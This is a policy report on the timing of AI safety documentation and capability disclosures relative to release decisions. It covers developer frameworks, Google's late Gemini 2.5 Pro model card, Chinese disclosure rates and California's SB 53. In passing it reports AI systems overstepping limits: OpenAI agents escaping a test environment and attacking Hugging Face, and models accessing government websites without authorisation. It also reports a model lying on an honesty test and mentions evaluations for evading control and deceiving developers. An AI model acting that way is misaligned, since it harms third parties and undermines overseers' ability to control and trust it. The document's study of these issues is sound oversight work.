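# When safety documentation and capability disclosures must be ready: before or after a release or licensing decision

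## What must be ready, and before which decision

Companies that train large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, write up the results and decide whether to release the models. The write-up, called safety documentation, records the risk assessment, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. A capability disclosure is a company's report to a regulator or the public on what it found a model can do, including any dangerous abilities. Both take time to prepare, and companies, legislators and critics disagree about how much of each must be ready before a model is released.

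A pre-decision condition is something a developer must do or show before anyone may make the decision. A post-decision condition is something the decision allows the developer to do or show later, usually by a set date. Most arrangements include both.

### What a developer writes, and who reads it

A safety framework comes before any particular model. It is a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards the results require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Staff have to apply the framework, and outsiders use it to hold the company to its commitments. These frameworks keep changing, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and a month later Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was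 redoing its own framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Evaluation results are the scores, the transcripts and the testers' notes on how they ran the tests. The main readers are the developer's own staff, and outsiders see only a small selection. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

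In the internal risk assessment, the developer draws a reasoned conclusion from those results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Employees may ask for a summary, according to the OpenAI text reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models together. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive it, and at least 200 employees get the unredacted text.

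The system card is the document for everyone else. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how a developer builds, evaluates and deploys an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is common practice to publish pre-deployment test results in them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) points out that hospitals, schools and public agencies that adopt a model depend on such documents because they have little other view of its risks. Simula compared Anthropic's card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how much of the content an outsider could verify.

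Last, an outside evaluator may test the model, or review the developer's reasoning, and report separately. Anthropic has given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A second opinion is rare but worth having. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half the groups.

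The public card began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed records of one or two pages to accompany released models. It included two samples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Its main concern was that models may work worse for some groups of people than for others. None of the template's nine headings covers why the developer judged the model fit to release. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole chain from data to product and not in the model alone. By April 2026, Anthropic had published a card of 244 pages.

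### Four dates

Arguments about late documentation involve four dates: when testing finished, when someone made the decision, when a regulator received the documents, and when the public received them. Outsiders normally see only the publication date and the release date, so they have to guess the other three.

Any of these can change independently of the others. Anthropic published the 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview without intending to release the model to the public, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned before releasing an upcoming model that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

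Dates on documents can also mislead. An Anthropic Risk Report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not promise that the report fully covers anything later. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one "published or updated" date per card. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in late March 2025 and its first card came out about three weeks later, but the page lists 27 June 2025, so readers can't use it to work out the original delay.

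### An invented launch

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model 10 days before its release, makes the release decision 2 days before, and publishes the system card 21 days after. This timeline is much more relevant to some of the critics' complaints than to others.

| Complaint | Does the timeline support it? | What else one would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Users had no public account of the risks for three weeks | Yes | Nothing |
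| The developer broke its word, or the law | Only if a promise or statute set an earlier date | The exact wording |
| Nobody tested the model before release | No: testing ended ten days earlier | Whether the tests were any good |
| The people who decided had no evidence | No: results existed eight days before they decided | Whether a written assessment reached them by day −2 |
| The developer kept the regulator in the dark | It gives no answer | When the regulator received the documents |
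| The developer invented its reasons afterwards | It gives no answer | What the internal record contained on day −2 |

Small changes would matter more than the 21 days do. If the developer retrained the model on day −5, the tests were run on a different model from the one people are using. If testing ended on day 5, the people who decided on day −2 cannot have known the results, even if the developer published them promptly on day 6. Publication on day 0 would have served users well, but it would not have shown whether the decision-makers had read the document or whether an employee had finished it the night before.

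### Which decision

Documents can be due before release, before much earlier decisions, or before decisions that someone other than the developer makes.

The earliest decision is whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A related, older rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For a model that reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must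 have adequate safeguards before deployment.

The next decision is whether to allow internal use, in which employees use the model for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. One of Anthropic's requirements applies after internal use has begun. If the company determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has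 publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Developers can also make decisions about internal use and public release separately. CyberScoop reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed a model's public release by six weeks and separately limited its use by employees.

In a limited preview, the developer gives the model to selected outsiders, knows who they are, and can end their access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it to technology partners so that defenders could prepare for its hacking abilities. General release opens access to anyone who signs up, but the model still runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model.

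Releasing downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is different because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. A condition due after the decision may still produce useful knowledge, but the developer can do little with it.

Someone other than the developer decides whether to grant a licence or award a contract, and can refuse until the documentation is complete. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. They also say that legislators may entrench policies that do not work if they write rules too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait too long.

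### Three positions on timing

The best argument for completing all documentation before release is that a bad result can still stop the model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. After release, OpenAI would have had to weigh the same finding against the needs of customers who had already built on the model. Writing the documentation may also help. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, describes documenting safeguards as a natural point for developers to pause and assess them. It adds that disclosing safeguards is effective only if deployment depends on having them. The same condition applies to documentation of every kind.

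However, rushing safety evaluations can make them worse. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. This is a developer's account of its own lapse, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible because testers with a fixed deadline stop looking when it arrives. Waiting also hurts the people who go without a model in the meantime. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases, records that companies have sometimes released models late there or not at all.

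Waiting for a complete account can also delay a warning. After its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, OpenAI waited until it could give the agencies a full account, then apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Although this was an incident rather than a launch, a developer with an alarming but incomplete test result faces much the same choice between sharing it early and waiting.

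Under a middle position, the justification must be ready before the decision, and the detail can follow. Decision-makers need the threats considered, the main results, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, but not the polished public version. Anthropic's practice comes close to this. In February 2026 it stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, and later published a longer report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Its external reviews also follow approval. When the policy calls for one, reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

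It is hard to decide what counts as detail. In its 2024 review, Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model does much better with several tries, the conclusion that it falls below a threshold may be wrong. Anthropic thought a large error unlikely, but a reader with only the justification could not have judged whether it was. Williams and Freund make the broader complaint that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

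The remaining position is to release first and report afterward. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking public commitments by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google called such accusations inaccurate and said, according to a later Fortune report, that it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made a final version of the model family fully available. Waiting has some justification, because a preview version may change within weeks and a long report on it would then describe an outdated model. But people use previews for real work, and a promise to report later is easy to neglect once the staff have moved on to the next model. *AI Transparency Atlas* finds that documentation often fails to keep up as models change.

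California and the EU also set different deadlines. California requires a public transparency report before deployment, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Under the EU's code for general-purpose AI, a report to the regulator is due when a model enters the market, though it can be delayed by up to 15 business days.

How defensible a delay is depends on the reason for it. Some facts appear only in use. Mitchell and colleagues recall that researchers and users discovered the systematic errors of commercial face-detection systems after companies had put them into service. This justifies adding to a report later, but it is a weak reason for having no report at the start. Writing also takes time, but mostly because the final version must be clear to outsiders, and colleagues who know the tests can work from a rougher draft.

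Hazard is the hardest of the reasons to weigh. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, partly because the full text contains material that could help attackers, and *Position* warns that openness about safeguards also shows offenders which models have weak ones. Often the answer is to limit who sees the disclosure rather than delay it, and Charnock and colleagues accordingly distinguish public documents from private reports to regulators. A developer that has found a way around its own safeguards could tell the regulator on day −2 and the public once it has closed the gap. If the gap is still open a year later, it is not obvious that the regulator should keep accepting hazard as a reason for not telling the public.

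## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card published three weeks after launch

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing that day about its safety testing. The first model card appeared 22 days later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking promises it had made at an international summit. They objected to the delay, how little the card contained and Google's silence about who outside the company had tested the model. Google has a fair answer to only some of these complaints.

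### From launch to the parliamentarians' letter

The dates below come from Google's documents, press reports (mainly in TIME and Fortune), and *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter.

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental" to the public without a card |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
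| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that the card is missing because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first card, now calling the model a "Preview" |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous abilities |
| 6 May | 42 | Google releases an updated version of the model |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover that version |
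| 27 June | 94 | Google updates the card for general availability and refers readers to a technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

The delay varied by document. Google published the first model card 22 days after launch and the first results on dangerous abilities after 34 days. Reporters put the card at six or eight pages, depending on what they counted. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole family of models, and Google (2025) was recommending it to readers by day 94. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, places this longer report in late June, "months after" the full release. That overstates the gap, since Google was still calling the model a preview on 9 May, at most seven weeks earlier.

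### What Google had promised

In July 2023 Google and several other companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth, they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them
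- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
- effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

The commitment contains no publication date.

A critic could argue that the document's introduction requires companies to publish test results before release. It says companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and the next sentence explains that this means testing them and making the results public. This strict reading is possible but strained, because the passage states a general principle and the numbered commitments come later. The reason given for the sixth commitment supports the critics better. It is that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and someone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 April had no report to consult.

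Google has little basis for arguing that the commitments did not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. They apply to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and Google was advertising that its model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) considered the model almost certainly covered. They also noted that Google made a similar promise to report publicly on capabilities and limitations in a G7 code of conduct from October 2023.

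The parliamentarians relied on a later document, the commitments that Google and 15 other companies agreed to in May 2024, which AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". Paragraph VII requires them to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risk.

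The Seoul text sets a deadline for assessment but none for publishing the assessment. It does require each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and it could also have set a date for publishing reports on individual models.

Google therefore missed no deadline under the wording of its commitment. The parliamentarians nearly conceded this when they asked the company to commit to a set timeline for future reports. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a promise to publish means little if the company can choose any date. Google published the first model card 16 business days after launch, one more than the EU's later code allows for a delayed report to the regulator.

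### "Experimental" and "preview"

In its defence, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that an experimental model did not yet need a card. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch. She said Google would publish a card at that point, describing the tests it had already done.

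Google released this preview widely, though a preview may change quickly. According to TIME, days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, saying that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The parliamentarians replied that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not release Google from its obligations. The Seoul text does not define deployment, and they asked the company to define it as the moment when the public can use a model.

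The card itself is the stronger evidence against the defence. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, gives benchmark scores for a model whose identifier ends in "exp-03-25" and describes the results as current to March. In May, Google relabelled the model in the card "Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore documents the same model that the public had been using for 22 days. Google had not needed to wait for a finished version, and could probably have published most of the card at launch or soon after.

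An experimental model may also never become a product. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google later published some of that model's test results for comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, a rule that ties the card to the production launch lets a company release a model to the public without ever writing a card for it.

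Google's claim that it tested the model before release is more credible. The April card said that Google had run evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, before release, and that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed test data and made the release decisions. The missing results led Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, to suspect that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He said Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google's account may well be true, since missing results are only weak evidence that the tests weren't done.

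There is more doubt about the tests for dangerous abilities. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level, so it does not need to test each of those models fully before release.

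In April, Google listed tests under this framework among those it had run before release. By the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google had removed the words "prior to release" from the sentence about evaluations and given the framework tests their own section. Google wrote there that its tests of *Gemini 2.0* had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, then gave results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying when it had obtained them. The change may be only editorial. But if the results came after 25 March, the council based its decision on a forecast from tests of an older model, and if they came before, the council knew about an alert weeks before the public did.

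### What the April card left out

The April card did not mention the alert, which was for hacking. Most of the card covers benchmarks, training and intended uses. Its safety results are five automated scores that compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the model broke Google's content rules on text prompts at a rate 3.6 percentage points lower. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". It named the framework tests but published no results from them, and it gave no findings from human red-teaming. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon.

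The longer card supplies much of the missing information. It covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, AI research and the ability to evade human control, and Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical level in any of them. On one set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy problems, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On a newer benchmark, designed to resemble real attacks more closely, it solved 6 of 8 easy problems, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

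This crossed the alert threshold for one of the two hacking levels, the one at which a model would cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the level itself. It planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

The longer card also has gaps. Google had no dedicated test for whether the model could greatly speed up AI development, so it inferred "likely no" from poor results on a related benchmark. For chemical weapons, Google ran multiple-choice questions and left the more demanding open-ended assessment to outside testers. The card reports only Google's internal evaluations, so it omits what those testers found.

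The April card's lack of detail seems a more serious fault than its lateness. If Google had published that card on launch day, users would still have known nothing about the hacking results. Publishing the longer card on launch day would have prevented most of the complaints, except the one about unnamed testers. For anyone concerned about dangerous abilities, the delay that matters is the 34 days between the launch and the longer card.

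Some of the numbers also changed between versions. In April, Google reported that the model's violation rate on image prompts was 4.2 points lower than the older model's. In May, it reported that the same March model's rate was 0.8 points lower. The reported gain in following instructions while remaining safe fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google explained that it had improved its evaluations and warned readers not to compare the new figures with those in earlier cards.

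Correcting a measurement is good practice, and a company that publishes later has more time to do it. But someone who reads only the May card can't see the scores that Google first reported. A developer that revises its results after a release should keep the original figures alongside the new ones, so that outsiders can judge the decision to release on the evidence available at the time.

### When outside testers received the model

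In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated the model, and a Google spokesperson replied with a statement that did not address the question. The first version of the card, published that month, did not mention outside testers. The 28 April version mentioned them without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the reports Google published up to June.

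In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute received the model only after the release on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release. TIME did not report when the other testers received the model, so they may have had it before the release.

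In the same month, a spokesperson said that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The statement is consistent with the dates, but many readers will have taken it to mean that the checks happened before release.

Late access for the institute did not in itself break the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the governments mentioned are those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Late access still matters, because a government tester that sees a model after launch can only advise on one already in use.

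Google's silence about its outside testers is harder to excuse. PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders take part. PauseAI is right to make the stronger charge about paragraph VIII, though "explicitly" goes a little far because that paragraph has no deadline either. Google could have answered a direct question in one sentence, but took almost five months to do so. The exception for risky disclosures also fits poorly here, because the names of testing organisations are unlikely to help an attacker.

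### Google's later releases

Google published the model card sooner for the next version. Kilpatrick (2025) announced that version in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* on 6 May, and the updated card followed three days later. Google was faster partly because it repeated only some of its hacking tests on the new version and otherwise relied on the results for the March model, as its framework allows.

Google was more cautious that month with Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it responds. In its blog post *Gemini 2.5*, the company said it was taking extra time for more safety evaluations and expert advice, and it limited early access to trusted testers, which was close to what the critics had wanted in March.

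Google DeepMind's list has 16 Gemini model cards for 2026, the latest dated 5 November. Google has evidently kept writing cards, but the listed dates are when each card was last updated, so they do not show whether it was ready at launch.

The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October, which may be when Google first published it or when it revised an earlier version. Google DeepMind now describes specific safeguards on the model's page, including a monitor that follows the model's reasoning and actions and stops it when necessary.

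### How common late publication is

A month before Google, OpenAI had released a product before its safety report. It launched Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later by TIME's count, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI also said it had tested the tool rigorously.

In April 2025, OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a technical safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks, though these fell below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

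The White House commitments do not make clear whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1. If "current industry frontier" means the frontier at the time of each release, OpenAI has a good argument that the commitments did not cover the model. If it means the frontier of July 2023, when the document named GPT-4 as one of the leading models, GPT-4.1 was probably covered.

Prompt publication was clearly possible, though. TIME contrasted Deep Research with GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches, which had same-day reports. Practice at other companies was mixed. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one, and by late August xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

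Beyond these individual cases, the largest count covers China. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, had reviewed 857 models. Nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released them between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
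| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The newspaper's figures leave 13 releases in neither the 31 nor the 813. The companies may have made general safety statements about them, which SemiAnalysis did not count as results. SemiAnalysis required a specific result for a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This standard was low in one respect, because a single toxicity score would have met it. Google's April card would also have met it, despite everything it left out.

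The count includes only what is publicly available, and companies may have run many tests privately. Some results also exist in a form that SemiAnalysis could not use. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT found high risks in some of the Chinese models it has tested, but it anonymised most of its reported results, so readers cannot match them to a model.

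The total also gives every release equal weight. Because the count goes back to 2021, it must include many models too weak for dangerous-capability tests to matter much. These models lower the percentage but provide no information about the strongest systems. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering hacking, biology and loss of control. Chinese law does not require such tests. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and the national safety framework attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities.

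SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies and gave no comparable figures for American ones. American companies probably publish safety documents for a larger share of their releases, since The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done so for some major launches. Measuring that share would require applying the same test to every American release, including previews and minor variants, and counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model whose results came late.

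## California: publication by the day of deployment

California now requires by law what Google treated as optional. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new one. Publishing the next day is too late, and the law has no provision for an extension.

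If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google would have violated it on launch day. The first model card, published later, would not have brought Google into compliance because it omitted the results of dangerous capability evaluations.

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

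### What the report must contain

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
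- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

None of this concerns danger. That comes in only for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its safety framework
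- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias and other everyday harms, which the 2023 White House commitments covered.

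A developer may put all of this in a system card. The law sets no minimum length for a summary and does not require test scores or methods, so a short statement that the developer tested for each risk and found it acceptable might be enough. A developer may also leave out the names of its outside evaluators.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could recover a deleted passage long after the release. The duty to keep records covers only redacted material, not the internal papers executives based their decision on.

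Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report on time, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### When a model counts as deployed

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law sets no minimum number of users, so one paying customer is enough. Use by the developer's own staff does not count.

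Giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore send an unfinished model to an outside laboratory for testing without first publishing a report. This is sensible, since the laboratory's findings may belong in that report.

Limited previews are harder to classify because most have more than one purpose. Anthropic's partners in the Claude Mythos Preview mainly used the model to defend their own systems, even if Anthropic also learned from their experience, so the preview was probably deployment. Google's "experimental" defence would have been weak under this definition, because few of its free users would have opened the app to evaluate a model. But the law does not specify whose purpose matters, and a developer with a smaller group of testers could make that argument more convincingly.

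For a staged release, the report is due at the first stage that counts as deployment. The law does not clearly require another report when the developer opens the same model to more people. A second report is due if the developer deploys a "substantially modified version", but moving from 50 trusted companies to the general public can greatly increase the risk without changing the model. Developers also often relax filters that run alongside a model, and it is doubtful whether this modifies the model itself.

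SB 53 does not define substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI designates as its framework under the California law, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest equivalent is a plan to run lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The tests help OpenAI decide whether to update its report. This procedure gives outsiders no standard for judging whether OpenAI should have published.

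A release by Google shows why the standard matters. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. She may be right, although the timing doesn't prove it. If she is, users had a new frontier model for seven days before its report appeared.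 Even if she is wrong, a jump that large would seem to call for an explanation of why the modification was not substantial.

### The other deadlines

Most of the law's deadlines fall after the event they concern.

| What the developer must do | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the transparency report | The public | Before deployment or at the same time |
| Publish a material change to the safety framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days |
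| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

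The framework and internal-use duties apply only to large developers, which must also review their frameworks at least once a year. All frontier developers must report incidents.

Because a developer has 30 days to publish changes to its framework, it could relax one of its rules the day before a release, publish a transparency report based on the relaxed rule, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The developer would have to justify the change, but only after people had started using the model.

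The incident deadlines are short, but they apply to fewer events than press summaries suggest. Under the statute, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas Fortune (2026) describes the 15-day rule as covering unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". The statute also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

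In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident may not clearly have met the definition. OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived it in the required sense.

### Who decides on the release

No California official approves a model before release. The developer does not have to submit its report in advance or wait for comments. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the summaries on internal use, but it has no power under SB 53 to delay a launch. The attorney general can sue for a penalty afterwards.

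However, the law indirectly sets a condition that developers must meet before deciding to deploy. A large developer must write and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". OpenAI must therefore test each covered model before deployment, withhold the model if the remaining risk is too high, and document why it considers the risk acceptable. These promises are enforceable even though OpenAI chose them and nobody outside the company checks them before launch.

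Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify," in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The weakness is that critics can more easily catch a company breaking a precise rule than breaking a vague promise, such as one to "consider honesty where appropriate." In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the rule did not apply to a coding tool.

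Gallagher says Anthropic responded to this incentive by publishing a separate, thinner compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, which left the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law. OpenAI also separates its documents. When it announced its new framework, it said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents may be reasonable, since a company might otherwise hesitate to experiment with ambitious rules, but the state may be unable to enforce the policy that readers know best.

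### GPT-5.3-Codex: the dispute over safeguards

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a violation of the law within six weeks of its taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model that the company had classified as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Midas argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had deployed the model without them.

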